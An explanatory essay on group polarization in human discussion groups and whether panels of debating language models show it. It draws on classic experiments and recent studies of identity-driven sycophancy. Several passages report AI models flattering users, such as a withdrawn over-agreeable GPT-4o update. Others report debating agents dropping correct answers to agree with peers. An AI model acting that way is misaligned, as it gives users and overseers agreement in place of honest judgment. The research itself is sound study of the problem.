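# Group polarization and identity-driven sycophancy in panels of language models

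## What group polarization is, and the claim about language models

Group polarization is the tendency of people who already lean one way on a question to lean further that way after discussing it together. James Stoner, a student at MIT, came across it in 1961 while studying decisions about risk. He asked management students, for example, what chance of success a new company would need before someone should leave a secure lifetime job to join it. The students answered alone, agreed on an answer as a group, and then answered alone again. Twelve of the thirteen groups gave riskier advice than their median member had given beforehand. On other problems, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain, groups reliably moved toward caution, so the effect was not the general taste for risk it had first seemed to be. In both cases, discussion moved the group further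 toward the side it already favored.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the finding into law and political theory in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). He wrote that deliberation tends to move groups and their members toward "a more extreme point in the direction indicated by their own predeliberation judgments". "Extreme" is relative to the group's own starting point. People who mildly favor gun control before deliberating and strongly favor it afterward have polarized, even if their final view is ordinary in the country at large. Sunstein uses the term for a change within a single group, whereas in political news a polarized country is one that has split into hostile camps. Groups that polarize in different directions do end up further apart, however.

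The shift can appear in a group's agreed verdict, in its members' private opinions afterwards, or in both. The groups in Stoner's study showed a clear tendency toward risk, but 45% of members' private opinions did not move, while 39% moved toward risk and 16% toward caution.

### Polarization, convergence and conformity

Suppose four people rate a proposal on a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for), and start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 1.5. If they all end at 1.5 after talking, they have converged, but the group is no more in favor on average than before. If they all end at 2.5, they have also polarized, because the average has moved further in the direction it already leaned.

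| Start | End | Average | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 → 1.5 | Convergence only |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5 → 2.5 | Convergence and polarization |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 1.5 → 2.25 | Polarization, with the widest gap unchanged |
| −1, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.25 → 2 | Conformity to the majority |

Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein use the same measure in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, where polarization is a shift of the group's mean away from the middle. Depolarization is a shift toward the middle, either of the mean or of opposing members. The starting ratings in the example allow both shifts. For that reason, *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), a study of simulated group discussions, also starts its members at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

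In the last row of the table, one person at −1 gives in to three people at 2, and the average rises from 1.25 to 2. Judged by the average alone, the group has polarized, but nobody ends up with a stronger view than the majority held at the start.

Solomon Asch's experiments are the classic demonstration of this kind of yielding. His subjects had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing people who secretly worked for him agree on a plainly wrong answer. Subjects ordinarily made errors less than 1% of the time, but under this pressure they erred 36.8% of the time. When one other person answered correctly, errors fell by three-quarters. Nobody gave reasons, and the subjects who yielded moved to the others' position but not beyond it. Sunstein uses this difference to separate conformity from polarization, in which people "do not shift to the mean of initial positions" but go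 past it to one side. Averages alone don't always show which of the two has occurred, so it helps to check whether the members who already formed the majority moved too.

### Panels of language models

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. In the experiments covered here, an agent is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions. Researchers give several agents the same question and let them exchange answers, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. This method is usually called "multi-agent debate".

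Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) formalize the debate procedure in *When Identity Skews Debate*. Each agent first answers a question on its own. In each later round, it receives the question again with its peers' answers from the previous round, and optionally its own, and gives a revised answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote over the final answers determines the panel's answer. Other designs use a judge, a further agent that picks a winner or decides whether the panel has reached consensus. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found a judge in 38.4% of the approaches. They count a set-up as debate only if two or more agents can present opposing arguments over several rounds, which excludes a single model criticizing its own work.

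Most of these studies use questions with a right answer, where conformity is easy to find. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of one small model on hard mathematics and science questions. Agents adopted the most common answer among their peers at rates of up to 85.5%. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so this figure is weak evidence about today's leading systems. It also cannot measure polarization, because no option on a multiple-choice question is more extreme than another.

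Opinion questions do allow for polarization. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues, and instructed them turn by turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Members reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of their replies under friendly instructions, and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. But their positions rarely changed. Members' choices at their last turn matched their initial choices in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the make-up of the committee. An agent's stated agreement is therefore poor evidence of polarization or convergence, which both concern positions.

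### Sycophancy, toward users and between agents

Sycophancy in a language model is excessive agreement, and the familiar kind is agreement with the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because, as it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was "overly flattering or agreeable". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did.

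The usual explanation for sycophancy is that training on human approval teaches models to please. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) think this puts too much weight on the user. They took questions that four recent models answered correctly, added a statement in favor of a wrong option, and varied the statement's supposed source. The models also followed the wrong statement when it came from sources other than the user, and did so far more often when the source looked credible. Telling a model that only an independent grader would read its answer made little difference. On this account, revising an answer in light of new information is useful, but sycophancy occurs when a model gives an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves. Whether a revision is warranted then depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new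 answer is right.

In the same experiments, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%, and some of those suggestions were correct. A low rate may therefore reflect a general tendency to keep the original answer rather than better judgment, which matters when comparing panels.

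If models defer to claims from many kinds of source, they can also defer to other agents. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy in a debate as agreement with another agent that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. For example, a debater might drop a correct answer to join a peer's mistaken one. This approach works when there is an answer key, but a panel discussing the minimum wage has none, so Shapira and colleagues' standard is better. Under that standard, an agent is sycophantic when it moves toward another agent's answer more than the content of that answer warrants.

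Part of this movement may come from the label that shows who gave the answer. This part is identity-driven sycophancy. To test for it, Choi and colleagues ran debates in which labels marked each answer as the agent's own or a peer's, then ran them again without the labels. If agents lean less toward their peers without them, the labels caused the difference.

### The claim

In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) studied TRUST, a system in which three agents, instructed to be critical, balanced and charitable, score political statements. Dietrich reports that visible model names increase the agents' movement toward each other's scores when all three run on the same model, and reduce it when each runs on a different model. None of these estimates is statistically significant, and Dietrich does not mention group polarization.

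Sunstein and Dietrich use "heterogeneous" in different senses. Sunstein concludes that deliberating groups should be "appropriately heterogeneous", and Dietrich concludes that heterogeneous ensembles of models are preferable to homogeneous ones. The advice sounds identical, so a reader might supply a connection between the two.

### Three meanings of "homogeneous"

In research on people, a homogeneous group is one whose members hold the same opinion. Brauer and colleagues (1995) define group polarization as something that happens in discussion among people with similar views, and Sunstein's theory is about such groups. In Dietrich's study, a group is homogeneous if its agents share an underlying model, regardless of their opinions on the statement they are given.

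A group can also be homogeneous because its members share a label. Sunstein describes an experiment in which some participants learned that their group consisted solely of first-year psychology students and was being tested as a group. Polarization was greatest among those who got this message while working at computers in separate rooms. A shared label can therefore strengthen polarization in people. Visible model names might do the same for agents, but only if a model responds to its own name on another agent's answer roughly as a student responds to hearing that the others are students too.

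A panel can have either of these properties without the other. For example, a panel running on a single model can include members for and against rent control, and models from three companies can all favor it. In the technical literature, "homogeneous" can also refer to the personas that prompts assign to agents. Motger and colleagues found a single shared persona in 44.4% of approaches and a single shared model in 81.5%, so many designs must combine different personas with one model, as TRUST's same-model panels do.

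Still, agents that run on the same model may share a leaning despite their assigned roles. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compared the majority view of panels after discussion with the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The two matched closely, even though the agents had started with different evidence and different stances. Such a leaning would be the best basis for comparing these panels with human groups, but it isn't enough to show polarization, because a pull toward the model's prior (the answer it favors from its training) can make a panel's views more moderate as easily as more extreme.

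### What an explanation by group polarization would have to show

Group polarization requires that the agents lean the same way before they talk. Knowing which model they run on doesn't establish this, so an experiment has to record each agent's position before it sees any other agent's. If the critical agent scores a statement at −1 and the charitable one at +1, they have no shared lean for discussion to strengthen.

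The panel must then move further in that direction, and movement toward peers is not enough. In the earlier example of members at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the member at 3 has peers who average 1, and the member at 0 has peers who average 2. If the member at 3 drops to 2 and the member at 0 rises to 1, both have moved toward their peers, and Dietrich's measure would count both moves as sycophancy. But the group's average is still 1.5, so the panel has not polarized.

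Finally, the outward shift must come from the arguments or from group pressure, because those are the causes that the human theory proposes. Members hear mostly arguments for their own side, or they adjust their views to stand well with the others. If an agent would have changed its answer when asked again without any peers, its shift is evidence for neither cause. The claim about names makes this test harder to pass. Hiding the names does not change the peers' arguments, so one-sided arguments cannot by themselves explain why agents yield more when names are visible. Group pressure could explain it, if a shared model name affects agents the way shared membership affects people.

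Group polarization would also have to explain why the mixed panel, whose agents come from different companies, behaves differently from the same-model panels. Human groups tend to moderate when their members start on opposite sides, so the mixed panel's agents would have to disagree at the start in a way that the same-model agents do not. Agents from different companies may or may not disagree in this way.

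## How a shared pool of arguments moves a group

Psychologists called Stoner's result the "risky shift", a misleading name because later comparisons showed that discussion can also make groups more cautious. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, discussion made American subjects, who already leaned toward risk, more willing to take risks, and made Taiwanese subjects, who already leaned toward caution, less willing. In both cases, the median view before discussion predicted the direction of the shift.

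In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in opinions unrelated to risk, and introduced the term group polarization. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, they had 140 male secondary school students discuss Charles de Gaulle and the Americans. The students rated statements from −3 to +3, first alone and then as a group that had to agree on one rating. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude's review of the early experiments, *Group-Induced Extremization*, reports that average attitudes to de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, while those to Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The shift persisted when students answered alone again.

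In a third experiment, participants rated how favorable other people's statements about de Gaulle were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Discussion raised the average rating of favorable-looking statements from 5.53 to 5.91 and lowered that of unfavorable-looking ones from 2.25 to 1.88. Of the three experiments' tasks, this one is closest to the task in the TRUST study, where agents score political statements.

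The shifts are modest, but repeated questioning probably doesn't explain them. Three other experiments in the review included people who gave their ratings twice without discussion, and those ratings did not become more extreme.

Most of these studies measured the group's average, which also becomes more extreme when a minority gives in, as in the earlier example of one person at −1 and three at 2. Lamm and colleagues suspected that this explained much of the early evidence, but accepted that it could not explain all of it, because in one study individual members had become more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, count more than 200 later studies in which discussion polarized attitudes when all the members leaned the same way at the start. Such groups have no minority on the other side to give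 in, so something else has to explain how people who already agree can move one another.

### The argument pool

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur proposed that people who hold the same position often hold it for different reasons. Any issue has a pool of arguments on both sides, and each person knows only some of them. A person's position reflects the balance of the arguments they know. In discussion, members hear arguments they had not considered and adjust their positions to the new balance. If most of the new arguments favor the side the group already leaned toward, the group moves further that way.

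Suppose three town councillors are considering a new tram line. All three know that it would cut traffic and that it would be expensive. Each also knows one favorable argument that the others don't: the line would reach the hospital, reduce fumes, or bring shoppers into the center. If each favorable argument counts as +1 and each unfavorable one as −1, every councillor starts at +1, with two arguments for the line and one against. After they share their arguments, each has four for and one against, and so moves to +3. All three now favor the line more strongly than any of them did at the start, without anyone having given in to the others.

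If all three had known the same two favorable arguments and the same objection from the start, they would also have started at +1, but discussion would have taught them nothing. On this model, they would have stayed at +1, because discussion moves a group only when members have new arguments to tell each other, regardless of how many already agree.

| Each member starts with | Start | Pool after discussion | End |
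|---|---|---|---|
| 1 common pro, 1 private pro, 1 common con | +1 | 4 pro, 1 con | +3 |
| 2 common pros, 1 common con | +1 | 2 pro, 1 con | +1 |
| 2 common pros, 1 private con | +1 | 2 pro, 3 con | −1 |

In the last row, the councillors all favor the tram line, but each knows an objection the others don't. If they share everything, they end up against it. Even in this model, then, a group that leans one way won't necessarily polarize, because where it moves depends on which side the unshared arguments favor. The theory predicts that groups will usually polarize, for two reasons. People who lean toward a position tend to have drawn more arguments for it from the pool, and, according to Brauer and colleagues' account of the theory, they are more likely to voice arguments that favor their own view. Councillors who kept their objections to themselves would stay at +1. Sunstein thinks the source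 of the arguments matters for the same reason. In James Fishkin's deliberative polls, where organizers supply materials with competing claims on each issue, groups do not systematically polarize.

Arguments also differ in how persuasive they are. If each councillor's private argument were half as convincing as the others, everyone would begin at +0.5 and end at +1.5. In *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, Hinsz and Davis (1984) varied the number of arguments and their persuasiveness, and found that both had an effect.

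The tram example adds arguments up, but some versions of the theory average them. Someone with two arguments for and one against has a sum of +1 and an average of one-third. If they then hear two more for and one more against, the sum rises to +2 but the average stays at one-third. Hinsz and Davis found a weighted-average version incomplete because it did not account for the effect of the number of arguments. Adding also has a drawback, since a sum can grow without limit, past the end of any rating scale.

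### Separating arguments from positions

In an ordinary discussion, people hear each other's arguments and learn each other's positions at the same time. Social comparison, the main rival to the argument-pool explanation, says that learning others' positions causes the group to shift. On this account, people want to be a little better than average by the values their group appears to hold. A student who thinks of himself as a firm supporter of de Gaulle may discover that his classmates support him just as firmly. To remain a notable supporter, he has to take a more extreme position. The psychologist Roger Brown described virtue as being "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree". If everyone in a group tries to achieve this, the group's average position shifts in that direction.

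The argument-pool and social-comparison accounts predict the same shift in a like-minded group, so researchers had to separate the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of knowing others' views. In experiments published in 1973 and 1974, Burnstein and Vinokur gave people new arguments without letting them know what the other members thought. Brauer and colleagues cite these experiments as support for the argument pool, since people can't compare their views with others' if they don't know what those views are. They also cite studies from later in the 1970s by Robert Baron and Gard Roper, and separately by David Myers, in which people saw the average or the spread of others' answers without any discussion, and their attitudes still polarized.

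Burnstein and Vinokur had an answer to this sort of finding. In a 1975 experiment, learning that others had chosen differently changed people's choices only if they then wrote down arguments about the decision. On this reading, people who see others' answers look for the reasons behind them, and those reasons cause the shift. This is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to refute, because an experiment that shows people only positions doesn't remove the arguments unless it also keeps people from thinking of arguments themselves.

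*What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* similarly challenges another piece of evidence for social comparison. People tend to admire choices more extreme than their own, which seems to give them a motive to become more extreme. Two experiments with 122 female students suggested that they admired an extreme choice because they took it as a sign that the person had good reasons. By the time of Burnstein and Vinokur's 1977 paper, *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, the dispute had narrowed. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron held that comparison motivates the shift and that arguments make it easier. Burnstein and Vinokur maintained that arguments alone adequately explained it.

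In a 1986 meta-analysis of results from both camps, Daniel Isenberg concluded that arguments and comparison both contribute to polarization, and that the effects of arguments tend to be larger. This is still a fair summary of the laboratory evidence, although the relative contributions can change with the setting. In *Polarization of perceived Procedural Justice*, a pair of studies with business students, arguments produced polarization only when students faced unfair procedures, and comparison produced it only when the procedures were fair. Groups with opposing members provide a sharper test, because the two accounts predict opposite movements in them.

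In a panel of language models, researchers can investigate the dispute simply by showing an agent either its peers' scores or their reasons, but not both. Researchers can't be sure what arguments a human subject thought of silently. An agent's written reasoning provides a partial record, although it may leave out much of what influenced the answer.

### Belonging to a group

John Turner and colleagues offered another explanation, self-categorization. People who think of themselves as members of a group move toward the position they see as typical of it, and what they see as typical depends on which other group they compare it with. When a committee of moderate environmentalists faces a mining company, the typical member will seem greener to them than the average member actually is.

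In this theory, a member's typicality is their average distance from the other group divided by their average distance from the rest of their own group. Suppose a group's members stand at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and everyone in the opposing group stands at −2. The member at 2 is 4 points from the opponents and on average 1.33 points from fellow members, a ratio of 3. The ratios for the members at 3, 1 and 0 are 2.5, 2.25 and 1. The position at 2 is therefore the most typical, and if the others conform to it, the group's average rises from 1.5 to 2. Conformity and polarization are thus the same process in this theory, although they are separate in the accounts described so far.

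Michael Hogg, Turner and Graham Davidson tested the theory in 1990 on dilemmas like Stoner's. They predicted that a group would become more cautious when confronted with a riskier group and more willing to take risks when confronted with a cautious one, and they reported results in line with this. This pattern is hard to explain by a shared pool of arguments, because the arguments inside a group do not change when the comparison group does.

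Self-categorization also gives labels a more direct role than the other human theories do, so it comes closest to Dietrich's claim about visible model names. If agents treated a model name as their group, showing the names should draw agents together on a same-model panel and keep them apart on a mixed one. Dietrich's estimates are in those directions but inconclusive. This would give agents a reason to conform, but it would make the panel more extreme only if the group's typical position were more extreme than its average.

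*How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences* (Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2026) describes an experiment that tried to measure how much belonging, comparison and persuasion each contribute. The experiment put 240 participants in Lyon into groups of five and randomly made some members rich and some poor. Each person privately ranked seven ways of dividing money among the group. These ranged from a total of €60, with €26.50 for the richest member and €1.50 for the poorest, to a total of €55, with €11 for everyone. Each ranking received a score from 0 (least egalitarian) to 1 (most egalitarian).

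Most of the participants then discussed the options in a ten-minute written chat, ranked them again, and ranked them a third time after moving to a new group without chatting. Their average score rose from 0.52 to 0.71 after the chat, then fell to 0.62 in the new group. Instead of chatting, the other 65 participants saw how many members of their group had preferred each option and wrote a short essay on the reasons for and against. Their average rose from 0.52 to 0.57 and stayed at about that level.

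Ferreira and colleagues use these figures to divide the total shift of 0.19 into three parts. They attribute 0.09 to group identity, because that much disappeared when people changed groups. They attribute about 0.05 to social comparison, because the essay writers gained roughly that much, and the remaining 0.05 to persuasion. Neither of the two smaller parts is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, but the two together are.

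The division depends on debatable assumptions. If people needed to hear the case for equality again in their new group, some of what looks like identity was persuasion that had worn off. The essay writers, like Burnstein and Vinokur's subjects in 1975, saw others' choices and then wrote down arguments, so their gain may owe as much to the arguments as to the comparison. The experiment is also not a clean case of group polarization, because groups moved toward equality whatever their median member had preferred at first.

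Even so, the shift lasted for some participants and mostly faded for others. The middle member of each group, who received €11 under every option, went from 0.69 to 0.87 and was still at 0.85 in a new group, as we would expect if these members had learned something. The rich members, who stood to lose money, went from 0.08 to 0.39 and then fell back to 0.16. Measuring only at the end of the discussion would have made both shifts look like changes of mind.

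### Repeating oneself

People in a discussion may also strengthen their views just by repeating them, regardless of other people's arguments or positions. Brauer and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effects of speaking and listening. They formed 35 groups of four students who were on the same side of five political issues, such as national health care and cuts to the military budget. The students met in pairs, and each had 30 seconds to state a view on an assigned issue. A fixed schedule determined how often each student spoke about an issue (zero to six times) and heard someone else speak about it (zero to five times), with almost no correlation between the two.

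Students became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. The effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments and worked them into their own. These groups might have differed in other ways, so in a second experiment the researchers told members of some groups to use one another's arguments and members of other groups to avoid doing so. Repeated expression again had more effect in the groups whose members used one another's arguments.

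Their explanation is that each time people state a view, they dwell on the considerations that fit it and gradually neglect the rest. In the tram example, this would change the weights of the arguments but not the pool itself. The councillors who share two favorable arguments and one objection start at +1. If repetition raises the weight of each favorable argument to 1.5 and lowers that of the objection to 0.5, they move to +2.5 without hearing anything new. The argument-pool model predicts no movement in this case, so it cannot fully explain how people's views shift.

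Agents in debate protocols restate their answers every round, so a fair comparison for a panel is an agent working alone that restates its answer just as often.

### A formal version

The sociologists Mäs and Flache (2013) turned the argument pool into a computer model in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*. They studied how a population splits into two opposed camps, which they call bi-polarization. In most earlier models, people averaged their opinions with those of their neighbors, which leads to consensus. Those models could produce two extreme camps only by adding a wish to differ from people one dislikes. Mäs and Flache wanted to know if an exchange of arguments could also produce them, without that wish.

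In their model an agent is a simple simulated person, not a language model. At any moment it takes into account a fixed number of arguments from the pool. With *p* arguments for and *c* against, its opinion is

(*p* − *c*) / (*p* + *c*),

which runs from −1 to +1. The simulation picks an agent, then picks a partner for it, with a higher probability for partners whose opinions are similar. The agent takes over one of the partner's arguments at random and drops the argument that it has gone longest without hearing. Then the process repeats.

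In one run, 100 agents each began with five random arguments for and five against, so every agent's opinion was exactly 0. In an averaging model, their opinions would stay at 0 because they already agree. These agents held different arguments behind the same opinion, so some picked up an extra argument for and others an extra argument against, and they then interacted mostly with agents who had shifted the same way. After about 30,000 exchanges, nearly all of them had an opinion of −1 or +1, in two camps of about equal size.

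This outcome depended on agents strongly preferring similar partners. In further simulations with 20 agents, Mäs and Flache varied the strength of this preference and ran each setting 500 times. With a weak preference, every run ended in consensus. An agent that occasionally meets someone from the other side learns a counterargument and passes it on to its own side, which is enough to stop the split.

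The paper also tested the idea on 96 people, who had to recommend a site for a leisure center somewhere between two towns. Each participant received three arguments, two for one town and one for the other. Participants first interacted with three people who leaned toward the same town, and then with four who leaned toward the other. Some participants could send only their opinions, some only arguments, and some both.

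The first three rounds closely reproduce the tram example in the laboratory. Everyone who leaned toward a given town had received the same counterargument, so only supporting arguments could be new. On the scale from −50 to +50, such a person starts 16.7 points from the middle under the model. Three new supporting arguments would give the person five supporting arguments against one opposing, and move them to 33.3. Averaging predicts no change in these rounds, since the partners already agree. Mäs and Flache concluded from the results that exchanging arguments can drive opinions apart even when nobody is trying to be different. Participants knew nothing about one another's backgrounds or group memberships, so self-categorization is an unlikely explanation.

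Averaging can still shift a group's mean if some members have more influence than others. Friedkin, in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, argues that such inequalities are everywhere in discussion and cause shifts. If members at 0, 1, 2 and 3 give one another's views weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, they will settle on 2, although their average was 1.5. But a weighted average can never lie beyond the most extreme starting position, so unequal influence cannot explain a case like the councillors', where every member finished further out than anyone began. It is easy to check whether this happens in a panel of language models, where the influence of one persuasive or stubborn agent could otherwise be mistaken for polarization.

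Sven Banisch and Eckehard Olbrich extended the model to several issues in *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (2018). In their version, exchanging arguments can also align attitudes on separate issues, so that a person's view on one helps predict their view on another.

### What the model requires

The argument pool can explain a shift only if members hold positions before they talk and base those positions on arguments. A language model prompted to be critical has a starting score, but that score may depend on the instruction rather than on arguments. New arguments would then do little to change it.

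For the group to shift, its members must also know partly different arguments. It is unclear whether panels of agents running the same model meet this condition. Because the agents share the same training, each could perhaps list every argument the others would raise. But a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and two agents may reach the same score through different arguments. Researchers could test this by having each agent list its arguments before the exchange and counting how many of its peers' arguments are missing from the list. If the lists largely coincide, the shared-pool model predicts little movement, and a large shift would need another cause.

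A new argument can persuade members only if they weigh it. An agent that adopts a peer's score regardless of the reasons given is conforming, and one that neither conforms nor considers the reasons won't move at all. To distinguish persuasion from conformity, researchers can keep the peer's score the same and replace a strong argument with a weak one. If the agent moves just as far, the argument didn't cause the move.

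Finally, members must remember what they have learned, or the shift will fade, as it did among Ferreira and colleagues' rich participants. People rely on their own memory for this, but what a language model retains depends largely on what the researchers put in the prompt. In the debate procedure that Choi and colleagues describe, an agent sees its peers' answers from only the previous round, so an argument that nobody repeats can drop out of the discussion.

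A group can still end up moderate when its members remember every argument. Mäs and Flache point out that if nobody forgets and the exchange goes on long enough, everyone learns all the arguments in the pool. In their leisure-center experiment, the pool contained six arguments for each of two towns, so a person who knew all twelve and weighted them equally would have favored neither town.

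## The Colorado experiment and other like-minded human groups

Mäs and Flache gave their participants the arguments, so their experiment shows what happens once one-sided arguments circulate. People who discuss politics bring their own arguments, which may or may not be one-sided enough to move them. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) describes a test of this with 63 Colorado citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Groups from each city met separately in 2005 to discuss global warming, affirmative action (preferences for disadvantaged groups, for example in university admissions) and civil unions for same-sex couples.

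Sunstein and Hastie describe the procedure in *Wiser* (2015), which Chicago Booth excerpts. They first checked that the Boulder recruits were left of center and the Colorado Springs recruits right of center. Groups usually had six members, so there were roughly ten groups. Members wrote down their views individually and anonymously, discussed each issue to try to reach a group decision, and then wrote down their views anonymously again.

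The Boulder participants became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs participants became more conservative on all three. The groups' verdicts were more extreme than the average of their members' first answers, and the members' anonymous answers also became more extreme. Many groups, even in Boulder, disagreed considerably at first, but a short discussion removed much of that disagreement. Many people in the two cities held overlapping views before the discussions, but far fewer did afterward.

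After discussion, each city moved further toward the side it had started on. This is the experiment's best evidence that discussion did more than teach people about global warming, because we would expect learning alone to move both cities the same way.

### Private opinions and public verdicts

Sunstein (2000) notes in *Deliberative Trouble?* that some researchers call a change in a group's verdict a "choice shift" and use "group polarization" only for a change in its members' own opinions.

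A group's verdict can shift without its members' private opinions shifting. Suppose four members of a Boulder group strongly favor civil unions and two favor them mildly. The two may agree to a strongly worded verdict to avoid an argument, without changing their opinions, which is called public compliance. In Colorado the anonymous answers also moved, so at least some participants had changed what they were willing to say when nobody in the group could see it.

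People who have just helped write a verdict may want to stay consistent with it, even in an anonymous rating. A rating taken after one discussion also can't show how long the change lasts. In the Lyon experiment on dividing money, much of the change disappeared when people moved to a new group.

The averages also do not show which members moved. Many of the groups began with real disagreement, so some of the Colorado shift may have come from members who gave in to a majority that did not move. Those members would still have changed their private views, but the change would be closer to conformity than to what happened to the town councillors.

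### Sunstein's explanations

In *Deliberative Trouble?*, Sunstein gives two main reasons for polarization: the limited pool of arguments in a like-minded group, and people's wish to protect their reputation and self-image. In *Wiser*, he and Hastie add a third, confidence. People who are unsure of a view tend to state it moderately because they know they could be wrong. When others agree with them, they become surer and lose that reason for moderation.

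For example, a woman in Colorado Springs might think that affirmative action is probably unfair, but rate it only mildly bad because she has not thought about it much. Five other people then tell her that they find it unfair too. She has learned no new argument, and she may not care what the five think of her, but she now feels safe rating it very bad. The argument pool cannot explain this shift. If the councillors in the tram example all knew the same arguments, they would stay where they were on the argument-pool account, but could still become more extreme on the confidence account.

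Whether agreement should make someone more confident depends on how the others reached their opinions. Agreement among six people who made up their minds separately is better evidence than agreement among six who read the same newspaper. Copies of one language model are likely to share their mistakes, so their agreement is also weaker evidence.

The Colorado experiment can't show which of the three explanations is right, because participants heard arguments, learned where the others stood and found that people agreed with them, all in the same conversation. They also stated their own views repeatedly, which was enough to make the students in Brauer and colleagues' experiments more extreme.

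Sunstein also expects groups that start out more extreme to be more likely to shift, and to shift further. He expects the same of groups with a salient shared identity, such as Republicans or lawyers, compared with jurors or experimental subjects. The effect should be greatest when the same like-minded people meet regularly and rarely hear from anyone else.

Part of the reason, according to *Wiser*, is that people find arguments more persuasive when they come from their own side. Sunstein and Hastie cite a test of a news correction to the false claim, promoted by the Republican politician Sarah Palin, that a US health care law would create "death panels". The correction worked on people who disliked Palin and on those of her supporters who knew little about politics, but her politically knowledgeable supporters came to believe the claim more firmly. This is limited evidence about the effect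 of sources, because the test compared different readers of a correction. Measuring that effect requires showing similar readers the same words under different names, as the experiments on labels and language models do.

### What Sunstein recommends

Sunstein calls discussion among like-minded people "enclave deliberation", and he thinks it can sometimes help. Polarization takes a group closer to the truth if it already leans toward the right answer, but makes the mistake worse if it leans the wrong way. For example, people tend to underestimate how long a task will take, and according to Chicago Booth's excerpt, groups are even more likely to do so.

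Enclaves can also help people of low status. In mixed groups, Sunstein writes, these people are given the least weight, and in some times and places they have been women, African Americans or people with little education. Talking among themselves first may be the only way for them to work out their views and eventually get a hearing. Sunstein therefore advises making sure that people in enclaves also meet competing views, and he sees several existing institutions as serving this purpose. American law prevents one party from dominating the independent regulatory agencies, and a bill must pass two chambers of a legislature, so people with different leanings have to deal with one another. *Wiser* makes the simpler suggestion that managers speak tentatively or stay silent, so that others say what they think.

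This leaves the problem of deciding which views a group ought to contain. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) restate Sunstein's point that nobody can say what mix of views is appropriate without first judging the issue that the group was supposed to deliberate about. To make a Boulder group on global warming more diverse, we could add someone who thinks that the proposed remedies cost too much, or someone who thinks that the climate is not warming. Either choice requires us to decide which disagreements are worth having. Picking members at random avoids choosing by hand, but then the mix reflects whatever the population believes.

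### Like-minded groups with rules

The Colorado experiment had no groups that mixed people from the two cities, so it can't show how much of the shift was due to like-mindedness. It was also small, with 63 participants in about ten groups. Members of a group influence each other, and one persuasive speaker could move a whole group, so this provides much less evidence than questioning 63 people separately. Unlike many organized citizen forums, the groups had no moderator or rules of discussion.

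In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) describe an experiment in Finland that included mixed groups. In 2012 they sent a survey on immigration to 12,000 adults in the Turku region and scored the answers from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most favorable). They left out people near the middle, invited some of the rest, and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. The experiment had 207 participants, in ten groups that favored immigration, five that opposed it, and eleven mixed groups with four members from each side.

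Everyone first heard a briefing on basic facts. The groups then talked for about four hours, including lunch, with a trained moderator and written rules for members to respect other opinions, give reasons for their own, and stay open to other views. Participants did not know how the researchers had put their group together.

Opponents of immigration changed most in the mixed groups, where their average rose from 4.33 to 6.12. But their average also rose in the all-opponent groups, by 0.67 points from 5.05. This is the reverse of polarization. Supporters polarized slightly in like-minded groups and stayed where they were in mixed groups. All the clear changes were therefore toward favoring immigration, whereas in Colorado the two sides had moved apart.

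Grönlund and colleagues conclude that rules of deliberation curb polarization, but their control group makes this harder to judge. The 369 people in it filled in the surveys but never met to discuss anything, and their opinions also moved toward the middle. Opponents' scores rose by 0.49 points and supporters' scores fell by 0.51. One likely reason is regression to the mean. People selected for unusually low scores on one occasion tend to score somewhat higher on the next.

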